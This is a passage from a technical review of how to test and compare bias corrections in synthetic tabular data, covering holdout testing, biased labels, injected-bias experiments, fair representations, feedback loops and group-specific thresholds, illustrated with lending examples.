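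Training the same models on the real records, the uncorrected synthetic data and the corrected data shows how much each step reduces performance. If AUC is 0.91 with the real records, 0.89 with the uncorrected synthetic data and 0.85 with the corrected data, switching to synthetic data lowered AUC by 0.02 and the correction lowered it by another 0.04. Evaluators should also report balanced accuracy, to identify models that reach parity by giving everyone the same answer.

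The gap in approval rates between two groups can differ greatly from one cutoff to another. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 60% and every woman 55%. At a cutoff of 50% it approves everyone, and at 57% it approves all the men and no women. The analyst should calculate the gap at every cutoff from 0 to 100% and report its average size, its largest value and its values at the cutoffs users are likely to choose. The average should ignore the sign of the gap, because otherwise an advantage for men at some cutoffs could cancel an advantage for women at others.

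*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, recommends testing scores as well as decisions. Scores matter most when a person sees them and makes the final decision. In the example, the average scores differ by 5 points, but the gap in decisions can reach 100.

Tiwald and colleagues' warning about treating sex and race separately also applies to testing. But Defrance and colleagues point out that testing combinations makes the results less certain, because each group has fewer people. If a holdout has 100 Black women and a model approves 30 of them, the 95% margin of error on their approval rate is about 9 percentage points either way. If only 11 of them have a favourable recorded outcome, changing the model's decision for one of those 11 changes the group's true positive rate by about 9 points.

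*Beyond Internal Data* cites work showing that tests on limited real data are unreliable and that synthetic test records allow more detailed testing. However, extra synthetic records cannot help much if the generator models a small group poorly. Combining several years of real records is safer if the organisation has them.

### Repeating the test and reporting uncertainty

Test results can vary by chance because four steps involve randomness: splitting the real records, training the generator, drawing synthetic rows and training the downstream model. *A comparative study of fairness enhancing interventions in machine learning* found that changing the split alone tends to change the results of fairness methods. Generators add more variation, as TabFairGAN did on the COMPAS dataset.

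A reasonable design trains a new generator on each of ten splits. Drawing several tables from one generator then shows how much variation comes from sampling. If those tables give similar results but different generators don't, the training is unstable and generating more rows won't help.

Each corrected run should have an uncorrected partner with the same split and settings. Golob and colleagues used 2,520 such pairs to test causal cuts in nine generators. Suppose three uncorrected runs have gaps of 13, 16 and 20 points, and their corrected partners have gaps of 4, 5 and 9. The gaps vary by several points within each group, but the reductions are 9, 11 and 11 points.

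Repeated runs test the method rather than any single table, so the table released to users needs its own test on the holdout. An organisation that generates 20 tables and publishes the best should choose it using validation records separate from the holdout, since the smallest gap among 20 is probably due partly to luck.

The report should give the number of runs, the average, the range and how often the gap reversed. It should also give a confidence interval for the published table, for example by resampling the people in the holdout many times. A gap of 3 points with an interval from 0 to 6 does not show that the true gap is below 5. Two random training sets that each contain 70% of the records share about 70% of their members, so a significance test that treats the splits as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

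### When the holdout's outcomes are biased

All these tests use real records, which are the source of the discrimination. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women deserve a loan, but a past lender approved all 30 men and only 15 of the women. The holdout's outcome column contains that lender's decisions.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded outcomes | Accuracy on correct outcomes | Gap in approvals |
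|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the lender | 100% | 92.5% | 15 points |
| Approves everyone who deserves a loan | 92.5% | 100% | 0 |

The better model scores worse when it is tested against the recorded outcomes. It also fails equalized odds, because its 15 correct approvals of women the lender rejected count as false positives, while the model that copies the lender passes.

The gap between groups can shrink when measured against biased labels while the real gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects in images and deliberately damaged the training outlines for one group. On a set of face images, raising the damage from 50% to 75% reduced the gap measured against the damaged outlines from 11.4 points to 10.0, but increased the gap measured against the clean outlines from 5.5 points to 17.0. The paper calls this the "biased ruler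 effect" and warns that closing the measured gap could increase the bias.

Demographic parity doesn't use the outcomes, but it still depends on who is in the holdout. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) proved in *How to be fair?* that even the truly fair model will generally show a demographic parity gap when one group's favourable cases are more likely to be missing, as in Blum and Stangl's example of missing people.

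Accuracy is harder to measure when outcomes are recorded with errors. Favier and colleagues showed that if these errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome, the recorded chance of a favourable outcome is a linear function of the true chance within each group. Unless the errors are common enough to reverse the order, both chances rank the people in a group the same way. AUC calculated separately for men and women can therefore still show which model ranks people better, while AUC for everyone together may not. This result does not hold if the errors also depend on other features, for instance if the lender mainly rejected women with children.

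The same theory can sometimes rule out an explanation for the bias. Favier and colleagues give an example with 63 male and 37 female candidates, whose only feature is their degree. Every man with a PhD has a favourable outcome and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so random errors cannot have affected the men, and their true rate is the recorded 71%. Two-thirds of the women with PhDs have favourable outcomes, so random errors removed at most a third of the favourable outcomes women should have had. The women's true rate is therefore 41% or less, compared with a recorded 27%. If men and women have equal true rates, random errors alone can't explain these records, though chance could not be ruled out in a real sample this small.

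The most direct remedy for biased decisions in the holdout set is to have some of the cases decided again. A lender could ask several trained assessors to reassess a few hundred old applications without seeing the applicants' names or sex. Their decisions may still be biased, but if a model trained on the corrected data agrees with them more than with the original decisions, the correction has probably removed some of the bias.

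### Injecting a known bias

When better outcomes are unavailable, the analyst can test the method on data whose correct answers are known:

1. Choose real data with little apparent discrimination and treat its outcomes as correct.
2. Set aside a holdout and leave it unchanged.
3. Add a known bias to the remaining records.
4. Fit the generator to the biased records, apply the correction and train models on the result.
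5. Test the models on the unchanged holdout. Compare them with models trained on the biased records and on the originals.

Van Breugel and colleagues did this with credit applications. Their dataset had 379 records, with ethnicity stored as anonymous codes. They picked one code at random to be the disadvantaged group and changed some of its members' approvals to rejections. A search algorithm supplied the causal graph. They trained neural networks on each synthetic table and tested them on the original outcomes, calculating AUC for the disadvantaged group. These are averages over ten runs:

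| Generator | AUC | Gap in predicted approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.743 | 40.5 points |
| Wasserstein GAN, ethnicity removed | 0.814 | 40.6 points |
| FairGAN | 0.680 | 51.0 points |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.713 | 51.1 points |
| DECAF, direct effect cut | 0.877 | 9.9 points |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.875 | 1.1 points |

Cutting DECAF's links for demographic parity raised AUC by 0.16 on the credit data but lowered it by 0.11 on Adult. One reason is that the credit test used outcomes from before the bias, while the Adult test used the recorded incomes. The credit graph also had only one indirect link to remove, so the models kept most of their useful predictors.

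The experiment suited DECAF because the injected bias was a direct link from ethnicity to approval, which DECAF can remove. It also assumed that the original credit decisions were fair. The main text says FairGAN removed bias about as well as DECAF, but the detailed results show a gap of 51 points. The replication team could not reproduce the injected-bias experiment either, so it is more useful for designing a test than for judging DECAF's performance.

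An organisation should inject the kind of bias it suspects. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, start with a numerical score, such as an exam mark, and lower it for one group before applying the pass mark:

biased score = true score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise

The penalty applies only to the disadvantaged group. If marks run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.2, each woman loses 2 marks, so a woman who scored 11 fails when the pass mark is 10. This harms people near the pass mark most, whereas flipping labels at random harms strong and weak candidates alike. Legast and colleagues also tested several ways of removing people from the data, and found that the type of bias affected how well each correction worked. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group damaged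 fairness much more than under-representing the group did.

### Whether fairness really costs accuracy

Most experiments on real records find that fairer models are less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether biased outcomes could explain this. They simulated people whose true outcomes were unrelated to the protected attribute, then changed some outcomes to disadvantage one group. They trained ordinary and fairness-correcting models on the biased outcomes and scored them against both the biased and the true outcomes, repeating each experiment on ten datasets.

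Fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting the biased outcomes, but they were more accurate at predicting the true ones. This advantage grew with the amount of bias. The result is compatible with Zhao and Gordon's lower limit on error, which is zero for the true outcomes if the groups' true base rates are equal.

The result depends on the groups really having equal base rates. Wick and colleagues also used COMPAS, treating its recorded outcomes as correct and adding bias to them. When they left the groups' base rates unequal, enforcing parity reduced accuracy if they had added little bias and improved it only if they had added enough. Enforcing parity can also overcorrect. When they made favourable cases from the protected group scarcer in the training data but not in the test data, reweighing produced models that favoured that group.

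NeurIPS reviewers accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) for its ideas despite finding its experiments lacking, according to the conference's published review. Later work by Legast and colleagues supports the paper's main point with more realistic data. They injected bias into real datasets, tested on the unbiased versions, and found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* argues that simulated bias is unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore introduced a dataset of students with two outcome columns. One holds the students' actual school results, and the other holds people's predictions of those results, which were biased against men. Models train on the predictions and are scored on the actual results, which may still contain some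 bias. Legast and colleagues report that some methods that did well on the predictions did worse on the actual results. The version that Defrance and colleagues used has only 856 records, too few for precise comparisons between small groups.

### Unequal quality across groups

A corrected table can satisfy demographic parity and still describe one group badly. Andrey and colleagues measured this problem without trying to correct historical bias. For each group, they calculated how much performance fell when a model was trained on synthetic data instead of real data, then compared the drops between groups.

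The researchers used nearly 490,000 American census records from the five most populous states, with about ten White people for every Black person. For each of ten random splits, they fitted several generators to 80% of the records and drew 500,000 synthetic records from each generator. The generators included MST, which models a limited set of column pairs, and AIM, which can capture more complex relationships. The results below are for versions without privacy protection. Distance is the average total variation distance for pairs of columns, in percentage points, and AUC loss is in hundredths.

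| Generator and measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, distance | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, separate model per group, distance | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| AIM, AUC loss | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| AIM, separate model per group, AUC loss | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MST, distance | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, separate model per group, distance | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
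| MST, AUC loss | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| MST, separate model per group, AUC loss | 7.3 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 11.4 |

Both generators reproduced Black people's records less accurately. Small samples explain some of this, because they vary more by chance. But fitting a separate model to each group reduced AIM's distance for Black men from 12.0 to 3.0, so the single model had evidently learned patterns that fit the majority.

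Better fidelity did not always make the data more useful. Separate MST models halved the distance for Black men but doubled their AUC loss, from 8.0 to 16.2. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models may have missed relationships that matter for predicting income. An analyst who uses separate models should therefore repeat the downstream tests for every group.

In simulations, Andrey and colleagues found two reasons a generator can do worse on one group than another, and their effects add up. A generator did worse on a group that made up 10% of the data instead of half. A generator that was too simple also did worse on a group with more complex relationships between columns, even when the groups were the same size. Strong privacy protection could widen these differences.

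In *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) found unequal quality in medical records they generated with HealthGAN, a GAN designed to protect patients' privacy. In their dataset from MIMIC-3, a collection of intensive-care records, Black patients made up 9.9% of the real data and 6.5% of the synthetic data over ten splits, while the share of White patients rose from 71.2% to 75.5%.

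Bhanot and colleagues then trained random forests to predict death within 30 days and tested them on real patients. Models trained on real data had a higher true positive rate for White patients than for Black patients. With synthetic data, the average difference was smaller, but in some runs it reversed and favoured Black patients, so not every synthetic dataset was fairer. On a second dataset of heart disease patients, models trained on real data were almost equally good at finding cases in men and women, and synthetic data widened the difference.

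### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The uncorrected synthetic table already has a much smaller gap than the real data | The generator has not learned the link between group and outcome | Improve or replace the generator before correcting anything |
| The corrected table has no gap, but models have one on the real holdout | Proxies still predict the outcome | Extend the correction to the proxies, or target the models' predictions |
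| The gap is small at one cutoff and large at others | The correction changed outcomes only near that cutoff | Match the groups' whole distributions of scores, or limit users to the tested cutoff |
| The gap closes only in models that use the protected attribute | The correction gives similar people different outcomes by group | Choose a method that doesn't set outcomes by group |
| The gap is near zero and AUC is near 0.5 | The correction has made the outcome almost random | Weaken the correction, or reconsider which features are legitimate |
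| The gap changes direction between runs | Training is unstable, or a group is too small | Use a simpler generator or collect more records, then repeat the runs |
| Recall is low for one group | The group is small or has more complex patterns | Use a more flexible generator, or try a separate one for each group |
| Accuracy falls on recorded outcomes but rises in an injected-bias test | The recorded outcomes may be biased | Review some holdout cases again, and compare AUC within each group |

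## Using one corrected dataset for many models

An organisation that has tested a corrected dataset may want to train several models on it. A bank, for example, could use one table for its loan, overdraft and marketing models. Jordon and colleagues argue that this would give an organisation a single approach to bias, whereas teams that each correct their own model may handle it inconsistently. They add that the correction has its own risks, which the organisation has to measure and monitor. Reuse can also help people outside the organisation. Van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that people who train models on public data may not notice its bias or know how to remove it. If the publisher corrects the data once, users who care only about accuracy can still get fair models.

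How much of the correction remains depends on what the user changes: the algorithm, the cutoff, the outcome column or the people the model is applied to.

### What carries over in each kind of reuse

A good correction keeps most of its effect when a user changes only the algorithm. Krchova and colleagues found small gaps with all four types of model they tried. The new algorithm still has to be flexible enough to learn the corrected relationships, and it needs the same input columns. Quantile matching, for example, loses much of its effect in a model without the sex column.

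A new cutoff is safe only if the correction equalised the groups' entire score distributions. TabFairGDT's correction, for example, may do little at cutoffs other than 50%. Sharma and colleagues' "ideal" distributions allow any cutoff, but only for the best classifier.

Most generators correct one named outcome, so a model trained to predict a different column usually benefits little. In the lender's reweighed table, men and women both repay 25% of the time, but 78% of the men and 23% of the women still have permanent jobs. A model trained on that table to predict who has a permanent job would still favour men. Hyrup and colleagues describe a similar case in which a publisher corrects a financial table for loan decisions and a user then predicts income from it.

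Moving to a new population can undo the correction even when the algorithm, cutoff and outcome stay the same.

### No guarantee of parity for every population

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, studied a related method, which converts each person's record into a set of new features called a representation. Users see only these features, both when they train a model and when they make decisions. Earlier researchers had hoped that a single fair representation would make any classifier trained on it fair. Lechner and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the population can change.

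The proof for demographic parity starts with any model that doesn't give everyone the same answer. There must be a man and a woman who get different answers, because otherwise everyone would get the same one. In a population where every man has that man's features and every woman has that woman's, the model approves everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Any representation that allows a useful model therefore allows one that is unfair in some population.

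Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another. A local bank branch then receives 80 loan applications from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that parity depends on the branch's 80-to-37 ratio, which the designer of the representation could not have known.

A change in the ratio of men to women does not by itself affect demographic parity, which compares the approval rate of each group. If a model approves half of each group in the training set, it will approve about half of each group at a branch whose applicants resemble the people in that set. The gap appears when the applicants' features differ, as they did at the lender's new branch in a region where men had more savings than women.

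### Equalized odds with two outcomes

Guaranteeing equalized odds can conflict with accuracy even if the population never changes. Lechner and colleagues considered two different outcomes, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They proved that no representation can both allow a perfectly accurate model for each outcome and guarantee equalized odds for every model, except in trivial cases, such as when the two outcomes are exact opposites.

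The proof relies on a user being able to apply either perfect model to either outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would repay a loan, and the representation also reveals who will move house this year. A lender could approve exactly the people who will move. This rule satisfies equalized odds if, for example, half of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters of each sex will move. The lender would then approve 25 repayers and 10 defaulters among the men, and 10 repayers and 16 defaulters among the women.

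Suppose a moving company uses the repayment model to decide who gets an offer. It reaches 25 of the 35 men who will move (71%), but only 10 of the 26 women who will move (38%). Both uses can satisfy equalized odds only if each combination of repaying and moving is equally common among men and women, so the two groups would need the same base rate of repaying and the same base rate of moving.

A lender that wanted accurate decisions would not approve people because they were about to move. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user: malicious users, who want to discriminate, users who want only accuracy, and users who seek a fair model. Their theorem about two outcomes concerns protection against malicious users. The proof about changing populations applies to all three, because it covers every model that gives different people different answers.

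### How far the results apply to synthetic data

A synthetic dataset gives less protection against malicious users than a representation does. A representation also converts the records of new applicants, so it can hide information from the lender. A synthetic dataset leaves those records unchanged, so a lender could ignore the corrected dataset and reject every applicant listed as "wife".

A publisher can therefore hope to protect people only from users who train accurate models on the table. The theorem about two outcomes does not rule out this weaker aim. Sharma and colleagues also avoid the theorem with their ideal distributions, noting that the groups' distributions would have to be nearly identical if every classifier had to be fair. The result about populations still applies, since any useful model trained on the corrected table will be unfair on some population.

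Other researchers get positive results by keeping the population fixed. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, asked what a representation can guarantee when its designer doesn't know how people will use it. They use two numbers:

- α is the total variation distance between the men's features and the women's. It is low when the features reveal little about sex.
- β is 1 minus the same distance between people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It is low when the features predict the outcome well.

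The gap in approval rates cannot exceed α for any task or model. If α is 0.05, the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

A low α does not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose half of the men and half of the women would repay a loan. The representation has one feature, which is "yes" for men who would repay and women who would default. Half of each sex has a "yes", so α is zero. But a lender that approves everyone with a "yes" approves all the men who would repay and none of the women who would.

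That lender is right only half the time, and with equal numbers of men and women β is 1, its worst value. Shen and colleagues prove that unfairness on seven measures, including equalized odds, is at most the larger of α and β times a constant that depends on the base rates and group sizes. The guarantee is therefore useful only for outcomes that the representation predicts well, and they argue that people are unlikely to use models that predict badly. α and β can both be zero only if the groups' base rates match.

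In practice, a publisher has to estimate these quantities from a sample. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the publisher choose a maximum parity gap and a confidence level. Their method works in four steps:

1. Split the records in two and build a candidate representation from one part.
2. Train an adversary to predict the protected attribute from that representation.
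3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit on the gap in the adversary's predictions.
4. Release the representation if the limit is below the chosen maximum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The adversary stands in for the most unfair model that any user could train. For yes-or-no predictions, the parity gap equals the absolute covariance between the prediction and the protected attribute, divided by the attribute's variance. The model whose predictions covary most strongly with sex therefore has the largest gap. Luo and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with two or three tasks each. Six other methods either exceeded the chosen maximum at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible and that future applicants come from the same population.

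These guarantees would cover a published table only if users also converted each new applicant's record into the same representation, and a table of ordinary columns cannot provide them.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) argues that fair representations cannot improve accuracy while the population stays the same. They might still be useful when the population changes, and the paper hypothesizes that their value then depends on the causal structure of the bias in the training data.

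### A generator that doesn't need a named outcome

Hyrup and colleagues built a generator called FLIP for publishers who don't know which column users will predict. It aims to make the protected attribute independent of all the other columns together, so every column counts as a possible outcome. It works in three stages:

1. An autoencoder learns from the real rows. Each training batch contains about equal numbers of men and women, and a penalty encourages the network to produce both sexes equally often.
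2. Training continues with a different loss. One term rewards the network for processing men's and women's records in similar ways, and λ sets its strength. Another term penalises moving too far from what the network learned in the first stage.
3. A diffusion model learns to produce new codes, which the autoencoder turns into synthetic rows.

The similarity measure in the second stage comes from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. This criterion compares two tables of similarities. Its value is high if items that are alike in one table also tend to be alike in the other, and with suitable similarity functions it is zero only under independence. FLIP uses a version called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scales the result to between 0 and 1:

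CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here K describes how the network's internal activations vary together for men, and L describes the same for women. Training raises CKA, which makes the two patterns more alike. This encourages independence but doesn't guarantee it.

Independence in the synthetic data would not be enough anyway, as the lender's shuffled table showed. Hyrup and colleagues recognise that assigning sex at random can produce good scores without removing any bias. They therefore added a test that predicts each synthetic person's likely sex from the other columns, sorts the records into clusters and checks whether likely men and women are spread evenly across the clusters.

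The experiments used four tables: Adult, the Dutch census, and the newer census tables for Alabama and Utah. Sex was the protected attribute in each. The results below are average percentage changes from the real data. PreFair ran with very little privacy protection, and the other methods ran with none.

| Generator | Error in guessing sex | Evenness of clusters | AUC for the usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
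| FLIP, λ = 4 | +67% | +27% | −10% |
| PreFair | +26% | +19% | −13% |
| TabularARGN | +14% | +7% | −6% |
| TabFairGAN | +7% | −9% | −5% |

FLIP hid people's sex best, but much of the information about it probably remained. Xu and Zhang measured a 15% error in predicting sex from real Adult records. A 67% increase would raise that error to only 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Hyrup and colleagues also trained models to predict each of Adult's other columns in turn. FLIP produced smaller gaps than the other generators for most of these columns, especially marital status, family relationship, age and working hours. TabularARGN and TabFairGAN did little to reduce gaps for columns other than income, while PreFair reduced them for only some columns. At higher strengths, FLIP was also competitive on income, although it had not targeted that column.

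This breadth reduces accuracy. A 10% loss would reduce an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.82. On the Adult dataset, the two general fairness measures stopped improving at about λ = 4, while data quality kept falling at higher values. FLIP can also generate impossible people, such as male wives, because it weakens the real link between sex and family relationship. Hyrup and colleagues suggest that users could remove such columns first.

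FLIP also cannot keep legitimate relationships. It would try to remove the relationship between sex and department from the university's table, and between sex and disease from a medical one. Hyrup and colleagues acknowledge that full independence may not be the best goal when the tasks are known. A publisher with two or three known uses for the data should usually correct the outcomes for those uses instead.

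### Training on earlier models' output

Reuse can also happen in sequence. A bank might train next year's generator on this year's synthetic table, or record a model's predictions as outcomes for the next model to learn. In both cases, one model's errors become part of the next one's training data.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated such chains using two sets of digit images, coloured to create two groups, and two sets of face images. When each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On one set of digits, the gaps between groups in favourable predictions and in error rates each grew by about 20 points.

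The damage came faster when each generator also learned from its predecessor's images. The synthetic images became useless for training classifiers by generation 15 on one set of digits and by generation 5 on the other three datasets. In one set of faces, the minority group eventually disappeared.

When tested against the previous model's labels, the chained classifiers had nearly 100% accuracy and almost perfect equalized odds, which hid the problem. A bank that tests its new model on last year's synthetic table could make the same mistake, so it needs a holdout of original records.

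Wyllie and colleagues found that using real data for half of each training set greatly slowed the decline. They also tried resampling each training batch towards equal numbers of every combination of group and label, which reduced the gap in favourable predictions on three of the four datasets. It failed on the fourth because the first generator had produced too few faces from most racial groups, leaving little to resample.

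According to *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), bias grows less when a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women repay, and a model predicts repayment from sex alone. If it assigns everyone the most likely outcome, it labels all the men as repaying and all the women as not repaying. A model trained on these labels then learns a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 20. If the first model instead draws each outcome at random using the learned rates, the gap stays near 20. Generators normally draw outcomes at random, which limits this effect, but their other errors can still accumulate.

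In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a small language model on 27,752 short biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions. In each round, the model received the opening words of real biographies, wrote the rest and then trained on the results. After five rounds, their measure of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

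They conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual warning signs appear. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so its improvement may only mean that the synthetic text was easier to predict. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 42% to 32%, which was a warning sign. With a different prompting method, the fairness measure rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model had also become worse at identifying professions. The experiment shows that feedback can increase bias in a language model, but not that it always does.

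There is less evidence for tables. *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals* (2026) argues that small errors in individual columns can compound over generations and make rare groups rarer, and adds that nobody appears to have studied this systematically for privacy-protected tables. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* says its coverage of protected groups applies to a single round of sampling, and warns that repeated retraining without fresh real data may cause drift. A cautious publisher would fit each new generator to original records and clearly mark synthetic rows so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

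### What a publisher can promise

A publisher can make a credible promise only about uses it has specified and tested. The promise should depend on these conditions:

- **Population:** the people a model judges resemble the real records used for testing. Users should compare each group's features, since matching group sizes are not enough.
- **Outcome and criterion:** the user predicts an outcome that the correction covers and wants the fairness criterion that the publisher tested.
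- **Cutoff:** the user stays within the tested range.
- **Columns:** the model uses the tested inputs, including the protected attribute if the correction relies on it. The user doesn't add or drop any.
- **Model:** the user aims for accuracy, trains on enough rows and chooses a type of model that did well in the tests.
- **Source:** the user trains on the published table, not on a new table generated from it.

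The condition on columns matters even if a new column looks harmless. Lechner and colleagues give an example with the following structure. Half of the men and half of the women own a car, and half of each own a home, so neither column alone reveals anyone's sex. But each man owns both or neither, and each woman owns exactly one, so the two columns together identify everyone's sex. A user who adds home ownership to a table that already includes car ownership could therefore make a fair model unfair.

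Under these conditions, a bank could state that, for the types of model tested, models trained on its table to predict repayment had approval rates for men and women that differed by at most 3 percentage points at every cutoff from 20% to 60%. The bank should also give the margin of error and describe the applicants in the holdout. A user with different applicants, or a different outcome to predict, would need to repeat the test on their own real records.

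## Correcting the data or correcting each model

The bank with loan, overdraft and marketing models could leave its records unchanged and correct each model during or after training. Developers often start with the data. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% of the GitHub projects studied changed the training data, while 17.2% changed a finished model's predictions. Most of the evidence on accuracy, however, favours changing the predictions.

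### Constraints during training

Training normally searches for the model h with the lowest loss L(h), which measures its errors. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, describe two ways to bring fairness into that search. A penalty adds a measure of unfairness, Ω(h), with a weight λ:

minimise L(h) + λ × Ω(h)

A constraint instead minimises L(h) only among models whose unfairness is at most some limit τ.

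The lender's loan applicants show how the two differ. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 400 of the men and 100 of the women have permanent jobs. As before, 40% of people with permanent jobs repay, and 10% of everyone else does. The lender's 25% cutoff makes sense if a repaid loan earns 3 units and a default costs 1. Approving everyone with a permanent job then earns 300 units, because 200 people repay (earning 600 units) and 300 default (costing 300).

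With equal approval rates, the lender can make a profit of at most 120 units. Closing the 60-point gap reduces profit by 180 units, or 3 per percentage point. A penalty of less than 3 units per point changes nothing, and a larger one closes the gap completely. A constraint that limits the gap to 10 points gives a result in between, with a profit of 150 units. With more varied applicants, the gap would shrink more gradually as the penalty rose, but the analyst would still have to find the right weight by trial.

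A common constraint method, exponentiated gradient reduction, treats training as a game between two players. One player trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible. The other increases the penalty for breaking the constraint, for instance by penalizing approvals of men more and approvals of women less. The first player then retrains with the new penalties, and the rounds continue until neither player can improve much.

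Such methods usually check fairness on the training records, which a flexible model may have memorised. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset with such a constraint. The tree was 100% accurate on its training records, so there was no gap in true positive rates between groups for the constraint to correct. On new records the gap was 8.8 points. Choosing thresholds on separate validation records reduced it to 1.1 points, and accuracy stayed at 81%.

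### Separate thresholds for each group

The other option is to train the most accurate model possible and then give each group its own cutoff. To equalise approvals at the lowest cost, the lender raises the men's cutoff from 25% to 40% and lowers the women's to 10%. Many applicants have scores exactly at these cutoffs, so it draws lots among them. To approve half of each group, it would pick 250 of the 400 men with permanent jobs by lot, approve all 100 women with permanent jobs, and pick 150 of the 400 women without permanent jobs by lot.

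| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Repayers among those approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, 25% | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Half of each group | 250 | 250 | 155 | 120 |
| Equalized odds | 322 | 307 | 190 | 129 |
| Half of each group, without using sex | 250 | 250 | 125 | 0 |

When the lender approves half of each group, it still makes 500 loans, but the expected number of repayers, measured by recorded outcomes, falls from 200 to 155. Any common approval rate from 20% to 80% gives the same profit of 120, because the gain from approving one more man with a permanent job equals the loss from approving one more woman without one. Parity alone therefore doesn't determine how many loans to make.

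To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must approve the same share of men and women who would repay, and the same share of men and women who would default. The most profitable rates achievable for both groups here are 76% of those who would repay and 59% of those who would default. The lender reaches these rates by approving 81% of the men with permanent jobs, all the women with permanent jobs and 52% of the other women.

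Drawing lots can give two identical applicants different decisions. Narla found that a widely used threshold tool gave different results on identical runs until the random seed was set explicitly (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Scores that take many values leave fewer ties, and allowing a small gap can also reduce the need for lots.

In the last row of the table, the lender can't use sex in its decisions and sees only job type. It then approves men and women at equal rates only if it approves both job types equally often. A quarter of the people it approves repay, and it just breaks even. A corrected dataset can't improve on this result for a model that sees only job type. With richer data, the lender can use a second classifier to estimate each applicant's group and set cutoffs based on that estimate, as Delaney and colleagues' software does.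 The next section covers whether the law allows group-specific cutoffs.

Thresholds can also make a fair model less fair. Narla tested them in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. The thresholds narrowed the approval gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points. They also narrowed it in the other 5 when Narla either left out very small groups or fitted the thresholds on records the model had not trained on. But they widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. One dataset appears in two of the evaluations, so the cases are not all independent.

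### The largest comparison

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compares ordinary models with ones that used corrected data or constraints in training. It covers 11,000 models trained on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each, in 11 scenarios with different tasks and groups. The main experiments used 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of method and model, so that no method lost merely because of poor tuning.

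Comparing the results directly would be misleading. A fairness method may do well because its underlying scores are better, and one model may be fairer but less accurate than another. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" every model by choosing group thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good its scores are without the fairness correction. They then adjusted the thresholds of the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation records to meet a series of permitted gaps. On test records, this model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

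An older theorem helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, choosing the best threshold for each group gives a classifier close to the best one that satisfies equalized odds. Counterexamples exist for some models and loss functions, but they did not seem to matter in these tables. However, on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from models that used a fairness method, including two that used corrected data, rather than from ordinary training.

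The experiments targeted equalized odds, which treats recorded outcomes as correct. They therefore don't show which approach is best for removing historical bias from those outcomes or for achieving demographic parity.

Cruz and Hardt also tested only two ways to correct data, and neither was a synthetic generator. The correlation remover takes out linear relationships between the protected attribute and the other features. Learned fair representations converts records into new features that hide group membership, and it can badly distort the data. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) found in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* that it cut the share of high incomes in Adult from 23.9% to 9.5% and gave every applicant in a German credit dataset a favourable outcome. A good generator might therefore have done better than either method.

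Direct comparisons between generators and thresholds are scarce, and in the one by Sikder and colleagues the winner depended on the fairness criterion.

### Three routes to the same classifier

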